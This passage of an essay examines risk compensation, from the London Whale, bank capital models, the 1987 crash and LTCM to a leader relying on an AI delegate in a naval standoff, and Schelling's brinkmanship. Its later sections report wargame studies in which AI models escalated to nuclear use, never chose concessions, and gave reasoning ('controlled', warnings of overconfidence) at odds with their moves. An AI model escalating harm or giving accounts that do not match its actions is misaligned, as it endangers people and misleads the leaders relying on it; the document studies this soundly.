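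The office had a limit of $95 million on its 95% VaR, the amount that daily losses should exceed on one day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded this limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days in a row. Senior managers temporarily raised the limits. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model for the office, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach without the traders having to shrink their positions. Over the first three months of the year, the traders roughly tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the debt that the contracts covered.

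JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. It had told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, and now corrected this to $129 million. The bank's own inquiry found that staff had been copying data into spreadsheets by hand. One formula also divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result.

The Subcommittee concluded that the new model had enabled the office to take much more risk. The old model might not have stopped it, though. Managers had already raised the VaR limit once, and the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The traders also added to the portfolio because managers had told them to reduce the capital it required. Selling existing positions would have been expensive, so they tried to do this by buying offsetting ones.

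On 23 March the head of the office ordered the traders to stop trading. Her order kept them from adding to their positions, but those were already too large to sell without moving prices against the bank, and more than $4 billion of the losses came in the following quarter. The prime minister would be in a similar situation if she recalled her frigates after the rival's aircraft had taken off.

### Believing a model or using it to get round a limit

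People may act on a low estimate of risk because they believe it, or because it lets them get around a limit on risk. A more accurate model should make those who believe the estimate more careful, since they have misjudged the danger. People who use the estimate to get around a limit may understand the danger very well, and they will look for a way around the more accurate model too.

There is evidence of both at JPMorgan. Traders had argued that the old model overstated their risk, and the bank's own reviewers approved the new one. But while the office was over its limit, employees predicted in internal emails that the new model would end the breach. In February another of the bank's risk measures suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it later lost. A senior risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage". He may have believed this, since the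 figure was far higher than earlier ones. But the office was much slower to find fault with the model that made its positions look safe.

A study of German banks gives more systematic evidence. Banks have to fund part of their lending with *capital*, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that losses fall on shareholders before they reach depositors. International rules that Germany adopted in 2007 let banks use their own models to set how much capital they need. Suppose the standard requirement is €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan, and a bank's model rates the loan as half as risky as the standard rule assumes. The bank then needs only €4 million, so, as with the trading desk, the same €8 million can support twice as much, or €200 million of such loans.

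In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used data on individual loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. For example, if a bank expected 15 borrowers in a thousand to default, 20 to 25 would have defaulted.

Some of this could have been honest error. A financial crisis began soon after the new rules took effect, and models that banks had built in good years would have missed it. But honest error doesn't easily explain the 2022 paper's finding that banks underreported more when they had more to gain. The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also found that loans made under banks' own models defaulted more often and carried higher interest rates, even though banks set aside less capital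 for them. A bank that thought a loan was safer would normally charge less interest. So somebody in the bank probably knew that these borrowers were riskier, though it may have been only the loan officers who set the interest rates, not the people running the model.

In a 2025 review, Behn and colleagues say that banks had less room to exploit their models when there was more distance between banks and their supervisors. The researchers favour simpler rules, such as a *leverage ratio*, which limits a bank's total lending and investment to a multiple of its capital, however safe the bank says its loans are. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they also argue that making the rules more complex is unlikely to make banks safer. But a leverage ratio treats safe and risky loans alike, which gives banks a reason to prefer risky loans because they pay more.

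A government could adopt a similar rule for confrontations. If parliament had to approve any deployment of more than two warships to disputed waters, the prime minister couldn't send three on her own authority, even if the delegate estimated that the risk of war was low. A rule that required approval only when the estimated risk was above 2% would be much easier to evade, because she or her staff could adjust the delegate until its estimate was low enough.

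### Portfolio insurance in 1987

In the 1980s many American pension funds adopted a strategy called *portfolio insurance*, though nobody promised to cover their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund's money to hold in shares at each level of the market, and the fund's advisers sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. According to Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, they usually did this with index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because futures were cheaper to trade than shares.

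The official inquiry into the crash found that pension fund managers typically put more of their funds' money into shares after adopting the strategy, because they expected to be able to sell quickly if the market fell (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). The prime minister sent the frigates for much the same reason.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and normally keeps $60 million of it in shares. It adopts portfolio insurance and raises this to $80 million, expecting to sell everything by the time the market has fallen 10%. Its worst loss should then be $8 million. If the market instead falls 22.6% before the fund can sell anything, it loses $18.1 million. With no insurance and its usual $60 million in shares, it would have lost $13.6 million.

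The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6% on Monday 19 October 1987. Prices had dropped sharply the week before, and by Friday night portfolio insurers had sold less than their models prescribed. Other traders guessed that the remaining sales were coming and sold first. On Monday, portfolio insurers made about 40% of futures sales, excluding those by market makers, and there were far too few buyers. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms blamed an "illusion of liquidity", meaning that investors had counted on selling much more than the market could absorb.

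The strategy could work for a single fund, because one fund's sales hardly affect prices. But a former member of the inquiry's staff recalls in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that by the time of the crash, investors were using it to protect between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. A week before the crash, The Wall Street Journal had reported that critics feared portfolio insurers selling together could turn a decline into a rout.

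Experts still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. According to Carlson, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, thought it had done harm, partly because other investors couldn't tell how much the insurers still had to sell. An inquiry by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the futures trading took place, concluded that it was only one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the agency that regulates futures said the trading records didn't fit the theory of a downward spiral. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, also doubted that portfolio insurance was the main explanation. When he surveyed investors just after the crash, many said they had been reacting to the fall in prices itself.

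None of this affects the finding that funds took more risk because they felt insured. But the inquiry's report doesn't quantify how much more risk they took. Share prices had also been rising for five years, so some managers might have bought more shares even without the insurance.

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. The fund looked for pairs of similar bonds whose prices had drifted slightly apart, then bought the cheaper bond in each pair and bet against the other, expecting the gap to close. Each trade made very little, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the profits worthwhile.

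At the end of 1997, the partners of Long-Term Capital Management returned about $2.7 billion to investors but kept most of the fund's positions. According to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, this left the fund with about $4.8 billion of its own money at the start of 1998. It held about $125 billion of assets, so the repayment had raised its leverage from roughly 17 to roughly 26 times its capital. A fall of about 4% in the value of the assets would now wipe out that capital.

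The fund's results had varied less than the partners expected, which made the higher leverage look acceptable. This resembles risk compensation, but the partners also had other reasons to shrink the fund. Good trades were becoming scarcer, and a smaller fund would give them a larger share of the profits. The steady results may therefore have allowed the decision more than they caused it.

The partners estimated that the fund's value would typically move by about $45 million a day. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors around the world sold whatever seemed risky. On 21 August the fund lost about $550 million, twelve times the typical daily movement. If daily changes followed a bell curve, a loss that large would practically never happen. The model had treated many of the fund's trades as unrelated, but other firms had copied those trades, and they were all trying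 to get out of them at once. By late September the fund had lost nearly nine-tenths of its capital. James Leach, who chaired a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the affair, said the fund had needed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a group of 14 banks to keep it solvent.

The partners seem to have believed their own estimates, since they had much of their wealth in the fund and lost most of it. Its lenders were also too trusting. Congress's audit office found in *Long-Term Capital Management* that weak checks by banks and brokers had let the fund grow too large and borrow too much. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999) concluded in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* that the main policy question was how to limit excessive leverage, which can spread one firm's troubles to others.

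In both 1987 and 1998, the models went wrong because they didn't account for changes in other people's behaviour. They were based on markets in which most investors weren't trying to sell the same things at the same time. An AI delegate trained only on minor incidents could make a similar mistake.

### Calm markets and later crises

Famous collapses, like long wars, are a biased sample of the occasions when people were confident. A broader test is whether people take more financial risk after a quiet period. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that calm years encourage people to borrow until the financial system becomes fragile.

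In *Learning from history*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested this idea with up to 211 years of data from 60 countries. Long periods of unusually low volatility, when share prices moved little, predicted banking crises, including crises that the researchers hadn't used to fit their model. The level of volatility didn't predict crises. In the discussion-paper version, they reported that lending and leverage also grew during the periods of low volatility. In an earlier version, they found that the effect was stronger in countries where financial markets were more important and less regulated.

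This is good evidence that people borrow more when markets seem safe, but it isn't evidence about models in particular, because most of the 211 years came before banks used them. Something else, such as low interest rates, could have both calmed the markets and encouraged borrowing. Still, VaR would probably strengthen the pattern. Banks usually estimate the standard deviation from recent prices. If a quiet year lowers it from 1% to 0.5%, the desk in the example can double its position to $858 million without anyone changing the model. When the standard deviation returns to 1%, the desk is at twice its limit and has to sell, probably at the same time as other desks with similar models.

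### How a crisis differs from a market

JPMorgan used a faulty risk model for more than three months. Banks should find it easier than diplomats to avoid misplaced trust in a model, because they can check its estimates so often. If the desk's new model were wrong, the desk would lose more than $10 million on about one day in eight instead of one in a hundred, and its managers should notice within a few weeks. Regulators also count such days over a year and penalise banks that have too many.

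A prime minister would have very few cases with which to check her delegate's estimates. Suppose the delegate puts the chance of war in each confrontation at 1% and the truth is 2%. Her chance of getting through twenty confrontations without a war is then 67%, compared with 82% if the delegate were right. Most leaders will never face that many confrontations, and even if she did and avoided war every time, she would learn very little about which figure was correct.

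Banks also have explicit risk limits, whereas no government has an official maximum for the risk of war. Limits let managers see when traders have gone too far, but they may also strengthen risk compensation, because a trader whose bonus depends on profits has a strong incentive to use the whole limit. A leader with no such target might not respond to a lower risk estimate. But if she keeps pressing until the estimated risk reaches the most she will accept, she is acting like a trading desk that uses its whole limit, and if the estimate is half the true risk, she will accept twice the risk she intended.

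The consequences of a mistake are also very different. JPMorgan made a profit of about $21 billion in the year of the London Whale. Long-Term Capital Management closed, but its rescuers got their money back. Traders can take a chance on a model partly because they expect to survive its failure, and shareholders bear much of the loss. A leader who risks a nuclear war has more to fear, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, so she may give a reassuring estimate less weight than a trader would. The size of the effect in finance is therefore a poor guide to its size in a nuclear crisis, but a better guide to its size in smaller confrontations, such as the one over the shoal, in which a leader expects to survive the worst outcome she considers likely.

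## What happens to brinkmanship when a leader expects the AI to stop in time?

*Brinkmanship* means seeking concessions by raising a shared risk of disaster. A leader may want some of that risk, because the danger of war is part of what makes the other side give way. The tactic works only if the other side doubts that everyone can stop in time, so an AI delegate that always stopped would change both how the two sides bargain and how dangerous the bargaining is.

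### Threats that leave something to chance

The standard account comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980). If the prime minister and her rival both had nuclear weapons and she threatened nuclear war unless the building work on the shoal stopped, the rival wouldn't believe her, because carrying out the threat would destroy her own country too. But she could do something that might lead to war without anyone choosing it. Schelling calls this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

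He compares brinkmanship to a quarrel between two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over whether he wants it to or not, so the other has a reason to row. The prime minister does the same when she sends three frigates into the path of the rival's barges, because both governments know that a captain might panic or a radar operator might misread a signal.

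Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff. The footing gets worse with each step, nobody knows by how much, and a climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the person roped to him. A leader who thinks her AI delegate can always stop in time believes she is at a cliff edge, where she can stand still, look down and decide whether to jump.

How long the danger lasts also matters. A leader can often deter a rival from starting something just by waiting, but to make him stop something he has already begun, she usually has to apply pressure until he complies. Schelling suggests that a 1% risk of an enormous disaster each week is somewhat like losing, every week, 1% of everything the disaster would destroy. A threat that creates this kind of continuing risk makes sense only if the rival can comply before the total risk becomes intolerable.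 The prime minister's threat is of this kind because the builders are already on the shoal.

As Pauly and McDermott explain, the political scientist Robert Powell distinguished between two kinds of pressure. His *risk model* applies when leaders can't fully control escalation, so each move adds to the chance of disaster. In his *punishment model*, leaders do have that control. Each side inflicts limited harm and threatens more, and nothing worse happens unless somebody orders it. For example, the frigates might cut off the builders' supplies for a week and then for a month, until the rival decided that the base wasn't worth the harm. A leader who trusts her delegate to stop may think she is using this kind of controlled pressure when each move is actually adding to the chance of disaster.

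Powell argued that if leaders are rational and keep control, nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that choice and chance can coexist, because nobody can be sure what a frightened leader will choose. They identify three sources of risk in a crisis: accidents, leaders' control of themselves and their control of others.

An AI delegate could reduce some of these risks more than others. It might prevent accidents by keeping the frigates well apart in fog. It doesn't lose its temper, but the prime minister might, and she can overrule it. It has no authority over the rival's officers. So even if the delegate prevented every accident on its own side, much of the risk would remain.

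### How far the leader would go

A simple model with invented figures can illustrate how trust in a delegate affects the total risk.

Suppose the prime minister will accept up to a 5% risk of catastrophe in one confrontation. She applies pressure in steps, such as moving the frigates closer or boarding a barge. Each step has the same chance of causing a catastrophe, called the *hazard*, *h*, so the total risk after *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With human staff the hazard is 1%, so she takes five steps, for a total risk of 4.9%. A sixth would raise it to 5.9%, which is over her limit.

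She then acquires a delegate that she believes removes 90% of the hazard. She is now willing to take 51 steps because she thinks the hazard is only 0.1% per step. But the delegate actually removes only half the hazard.

| Case | Hazard she believes | True hazard | Steps taken | True total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 1% | 1% | 5 | 4.9% |
| AI delegate, accurate belief | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10 | 4.9% |
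| AI delegate, false belief | 0.1% | 0.5% | 51 | 22.6% |
| AI delegate, false belief, dispute ends early | 0.1% | 0.5% | 8 | 3.9% |

The leader's false belief makes her underestimate the remaining hazard by a factor of five. If she takes every step she is willing to take, the total risk is nearly five times what she meant to accept. A better delegate wouldn't necessarily reduce this error. If it removed 95% of the hazard and she believed it removed 99%, the remaining hazard would again be five times what she thought. She would be willing to take 512 steps, and taking them all would again carry a total risk of 22.6%.

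The false belief does harm only if the dispute lasts long enough. With a true hazard of 0.5%, she doesn't exceed the risk she ran with human staff until the eleventh step. If the rival gives way after eight steps, she has run less risk than she did with human staff, even though she badly overrated the delegate.

Few crises have eleven separate dangerous steps, but the problem can arise in fewer if each step is more dangerous than the last, as on Schelling's slope. The model assumes that every step is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that with human staff the first step carries a 1% hazard, the second 2%, the third 3% and so on. The prime minister would stop after two steps, at a total risk of 3.0%. If she believed that a delegate removed 90% of each hazard, she would be ready to take nine. If it actually removed only half, those nine steps would carry a total risk of 20.4%, and from the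 fourth step onwards her total risk would be higher than the 3.0% she would have run with human staff.

The model also assumes that the leader always takes risks up to her 5% limit. She therefore loses all the added safety even when her belief is accurate, which is a feedback factor of −1 on Evans's measure. A leader who had no use for more than five steps would still take only five with the delegate, and her risk would fall to 2.5%.

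Another leader might not keep a running total of the risk. After ten steps without a disaster, she might consider only the small hazard of the next one. Schelling points out that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. Even in the worst case in the table, the prime minister has a 77% chance of getting through all 51 steps unharmed, and if she did, she would probably take it as proof that her delegate works.

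### What the rival believes

So far the rival has had no decisions to make. A fuller model would let both sides choose at every stage, like the one Dixit, McAdams and Skeath built for the Cuban missile crisis in *We haven’t got but one more day* (2023). But even a rough calculation shows why the rival's beliefs matter.

Suppose the rival leader would gain 1 from finishing the base and lose 150 in a war. If the prime minister's next step has a 1% chance of starting a war, holding out carries an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the base is worth, so he gives way. If he knows that her AI delegate reduces the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss is only 0.15, and he keeps building. To frighten him as much as before, she would have to do something ten times as dangerous, which would bring the chance of war back to 1%.

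In this example, the leader gives up all the added safety without misjudging anything. Fear of war put pressure on the rival, so a delegate that reduces the danger also reduces the pressure. Schelling likewise argues that when a country threatens limited war, reducing the risk to itself also reduces the risk to the enemy, and that too much safety "may degrade the threat".

He also imagines a driver whose passenger has pulled a gun. The driver speeds up and refuses to slow down until the passenger throws the gun out of the window. This can work because a fatal crash becomes gradually more likely as the car goes faster. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the passenger could ignore any lower speed. A rival who was sure the prime minister's delegate would always stop in time could ignore the frigates in the same way.

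The frigates would still have some effect, because they can block barges even if nobody fears a war. Schelling separates the direct costs of a limited conflict from the risk that it will grow. A leader with a reliable delegate might therefore rely more on direct force. Powell later built a model in which using more military power means running more risk, and a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side. If the prime minister thought her delegate let her use more power without running more risk, she might send six frigates instead of three.

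When both leaders have delegates, each may count on the other's to stop. Suppose each is 95% sure that the other side's ships will turn away at the last moment. Each then sees only a 5% risk of collision if he or she orders the delegate to hold course. If both give that order, both delegates obey and the ships collide. Both leaders judged their own systems correctly but misjudged each other's orders.

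AI delegates might also help prevent such a collision. Two AI systems could exchange positions and agree within seconds to turn away together, which two tired captains might not manage. But both leaders would have to allow this, and a leader confident that the other side would accept a truce at any moment would have a reason to wait a little longer before offering one.

### Automation that makes stopping harder

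A government can also use automation to make it harder for itself to stop. Schelling imagines a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. The owner sets it going and proves to the enemy that nobody can switch it off until the enemy complies. In a footnote, Schelling adds that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the enemy has less reason to prolong the danger by testing the owner's nerve.

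The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system partly resembled this. Once activated, it monitored sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an officer in a bunker. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, and the officer still made the final decision.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation could also make a threat more effective in an offensive war. Participants from two samples of the British public and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version humans controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected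 a NATO attack.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 800 people | Public, about 1,060 people, milder wording | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed likelier if NATO intervened | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No |
| Less support for intervening | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed likelier | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to intervene when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The MPs also read both versions, while each member of the public read only one. Showing the MPs both versions made the most of a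 small sample, but it may have encouraged them to give different answers.

A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first public sample, automation made both seem more dangerous by about the same amount. Nuclear use seemed about 12 points more likely if NATO intervened, and an accidental launch seemed about 13 points more likely if NATO stayed out. People who were only weighing the risks would therefore have had little new reason to back down. Some backed down anyway, perhaps because the system frightened them.

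Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that these effects were modest. Participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, because it wouldn't want to share the code, and its rivals would know that it had a reason to bluff. An automated threat may also have drawbacks later. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz found that an automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending than a vague threat did.

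The experiments didn't include a system designed to stop. But if automation adds pressure by making it harder to stop, a system that reliably stops probably reduces that pressure. The prime minister would like her rival to believe that her ships can't turn back, while she herself believes they can. She would have to deceive him about her system. If she succeeded, he would expect her to press on and might fire first.

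### Do AI systems stop?

All this assumes that the AI would at least try to stop. Some of the best evidence on whether current systems do comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three AI models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also gave nuclear-level moves a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming an action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had made the move learned that this was unintended.

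The models rarely backed down. They fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other country in 76%. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of various sizes, but no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of moves. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other reduced its own level of force only a quarter of the time.

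Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule pushed it to the top. In its written reasoning for one of these, GPT-5.2 had described its nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The games illustrate how a system can choose a stopping point and still go past it, but we can't use them to estimate how often this would happen in a real crisis, because Payne set the odds of an accident himself.

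The games also provide some support for Schelling's view that too much safety weakens a threat. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents came to expect this and kept escalating, and it lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight games. In two of these games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint in its reasoning just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. Gemini had relied on the other side to stop, as the two leaders with delegates did.

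In one assessment, Claude warned that its analytical approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics". On the same turn, it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. A leader who read such a warning in her delegate's report might take it as a sign of good judgement, but the warning had no visible effect on Claude's move.

### Models, training texts and the rules of the game

Payne's rules may have encouraged the models to escalate. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player trying to win therefore had little reason to concede anything. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly, and that newer models may behave differently.

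*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), a reply to Payne, argues that games between AI models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Panda and Reddie suggest that the models behaved as they did because they learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a crisis or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that never become training data.

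Their first objection matters less here, because the question is how an AI delegate would behave. Their explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline and so aggressive with one.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, think the design of the game may be responsible for the escalation. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran their own simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players. The players set their own aims and could propose any move they liked. They avoided war, even when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

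League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, including that his models chose from a fixed list of moves. They accept that they can't tell which difference mattered. But players could propose any move in their version that turned nuclear, so escalation doesn't require a fixed list. They suggest running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and the type of moves separately.

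If they are right about goals, this is a problem for anyone relying on a faithful delegate, because a more faithful delegate would pursue its goal more persistently. Researchers can leave the goal out of a game, but a leader who starts a confrontation wants something from it. The prime minister would tell her delegate to get the building work stopped, which is very similar to the instruction that led to nuclear use in League and Dawson's game.

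The leader could also tell the AI to avoid escalation, and some evidence suggests this would help. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame in which a small AI model played eight countries. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%.

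They conclude that calls to restrict the use of such models in national security are premature. This seems too confident, because they ran each version only ten times, with one model. They also didn't measure whether countries in the game achieved their aims. If the delegate avoided escalation by letting the rival finish his base, the prime minister might well delete the instruction.

Small changes in wording can unintentionally change what an AI model decides. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which launching a nuclear weapon is always the best move for winning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that some of the nine models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. It also cites research in which rewording a crisis scenario, or just running it again, changed what models decided.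 An AI that stopped in every rehearsal might therefore not stop in a real crisis, where the wording would be new.

League and Dawson found a related problem in games about Napoleon's wars. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. The model seems to have been repeating history instead of responding to the situation. A delegate might handle a crisis well if it resembled a famous one, but badly if the resemblance was only superficial.

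### Why a faithful delegate may still fail to stop a war

Suppose the prime minister's AI delegate is competent and faithful, and she has ordered it to stop if the risk of war becomes too high. It could still fail to prevent a war, mainly because both sides have to stop to avoid one.

When the frigates turn around, the rival may think they are moving into a better position to fire, or that one more push will drive them away for good. If a frigate has fired by mistake, the delegate can report this within seconds, but a government that had fired on purpose might send the same message. In Payne's games, opponents saw only the escalated move and could not check whether it was an accident.

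Some actions can't be undone. In Schelling's example of the car, there is always a delay between the driver speeding up and the passenger complying, and the car can crash in that time. If a frigate launches a missile that its crew can't recall, even a perfect decision to stop one second later can't protect the people on the barge.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Schelling notes that neither side may be willing to back down if doing so would leave it exposed to attack, even briefly. If the rival's aircraft are already in the air, three frigates sailing home with their defences switched off are an easy target. The delegate and the rival may both judge correctly that it is safer to keep their forces ready to fire, but each side's precaution then gives the other more reason to shoot first.

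The prime minister's orders may also conflict. She wants to stop the building work and avoid war, and at some point the delegate may be unable to do both. Unless she has told it how much risk the shoal is worth, it will have to guess. Schelling observes that people acting on delegated authority may be unable to reproduce the decision their leader would have made. This applies to an AI system too, especially since the prime minister may not know what she would decide until she is in the crisis.

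Even if her orders had been clear, she could change them. Suppose a missile sinks one of the frigates and kills forty sailors. The delegate recommends withdrawing the other two, as she told it to when she was calmer. But she is angry and ashamed, and the rival is celebrating on television. Pauly and McDermott's point about self-control applies to her now, however calm the delegate's advice. A faithful delegate will obey if she orders it to fire.

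## Would accurate AI risk assessments hold leaders back?

In most of the dangerous cases so far, a leader has overrated her AI delegate. Accurate risk estimates from the delegate would correct that error if she believed them. If governments go to war because they misjudge their chances, good estimates on both sides should also prevent some wars. This is probably the best argument for using AI in a crisis. But accurate information can also embolden a leader who had held back out of uncertainty, as the prime minister did because of the admiral's doubts.

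### Wars that better estimates might prevent

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that when a diplomatic crisis ends in war, it is usually because the two sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" (quoted in Slantchev and Tarar, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, 2011). Each side expects to do well by fighting, so neither accepts what the other offers. Political scientists call this *mutual optimism*.

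*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how wrong estimates can prevent a settlement. War is costly for both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose the shoal and its fishing grounds can be divided and are worth 100 to each government. The prime minister has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. On average, fighting would give her 50 and her rival 30, so both would be better off with any division that gives her between 50 and 70. But suppose she thinks her chance of winning is 80%, and he thinks his is 70%. She will hold out for at least 70 and he for at least 60, but there is only 100 to divide. If both had AI delegates that correctly estimated her chance at 60%, they could settle.

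Fearon adds that miscalculation can't be the whole explanation, because the two leaders could compare what they know. They don't, because each has private information about their own forces and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. An AI delegate might partly solve this problem by estimating the rival's strength from satellite images and intercepted messages. It would probably be worse at estimating the rival's resolve, which even the rival may not know.

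In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) doubt that mutual optimism can cause wars between rational leaders. They imagine a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. The higher number wins, but they play only if both agree, and each pays a small fee to play. Alice rolls a 4, so she is more likely to win than lose. But Bob wouldn't agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, the best she can hope for is a tie. So both should refuse with a 4, and the same reasoning then applies to a 5. That leaves only sixes, which always tie, so neither should ever play. In the same way, a rival's willingness to fight is evidence that he is strong, and an optimistic leader should take it into account.

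The argument assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either can choose a settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar object that this assumption lets one government impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their model, one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war.

Suppose the prime minister must offer her rival a share of the 100 without knowing whether his navy is strong or weak. He has a 70% chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak. War again costs each side 10, so he will accept 60 in either case but 30 only if his navy is weak. Offering 60 leaves her with a certain 40. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, offering 30 gives her an average of 45, because she keeps 70 if his navy is weak and gets an average of 20 from a war if it is strong. She therefore offers 30, which carries a 50% chance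 of war.

Slantchev and Tarar would call her optimistic, since she thinks her rival is likely enough to be weak to make the gamble worthwhile. This is a loose use of the word, because with these figures she would make the same offer even if she thought he was slightly more likely to be strong. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay reply that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism and war don't have to occur together. Much of this dispute is about definitions, but under any of them, a delegate that could tell her for certain whether his navy was strong would let her make the right offer every time, so there would be no war in this model.

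Accurate estimates would do much less to address Fearon's other causes of war. One is a commitment problem, in which the two sides can find a settlement but can't trust each other to keep it. If the delegate correctly forecasts that the rival's navy will double in ten years, the prime minister may prefer to fight now, because the rival can't bind itself not to use those ships later. According to Copeland, Germany reasoned this way about Russia in 1914. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems could also lead to a pre-emptive war against a state that is close to building superintelligent AI. Fearon mentions two other possible causes. One is that the two sides can't divide what they are fighting over, though he finds this less convincing. The other is that leaders gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, which better estimates wouldn't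 change.

### How accurate information can add risk

Suppose a leader enters a crisis only if she thinks the risk of war is below 5%. She knows that crises carry an average risk of 10%, but she can't tell the safer ones from the others, so she never enters one. Then she acquires an AI delegate that correctly rates half of them at a 2% risk and half at 18%. She now enters the safer half, so her risk of war rises from zero to 1% per crisis that arises, even though the delegate's assessments are accurate and her limit hasn't changed.

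The same delegate restrains her if the risks are different. If half of all crises carry a 1% risk and half carry 7%, she enters them all without the delegate because the average risk is 4%. The delegate's assessments let her identify the 7% crises and stay out of them.

| | Average risk 10% | Average risk 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the safer half | 2% | 1% |
| Risk in the more dangerous half | 18% | 7% |
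| Crises entered without the delegate | None | All |
| Risk of war per crisis that arises, without the delegate | 0% | 4% |
| Crises entered with the delegate | The safer half | The safer half |
| Risk of war per crisis that arises, with the delegate | 1% | 0.5% |

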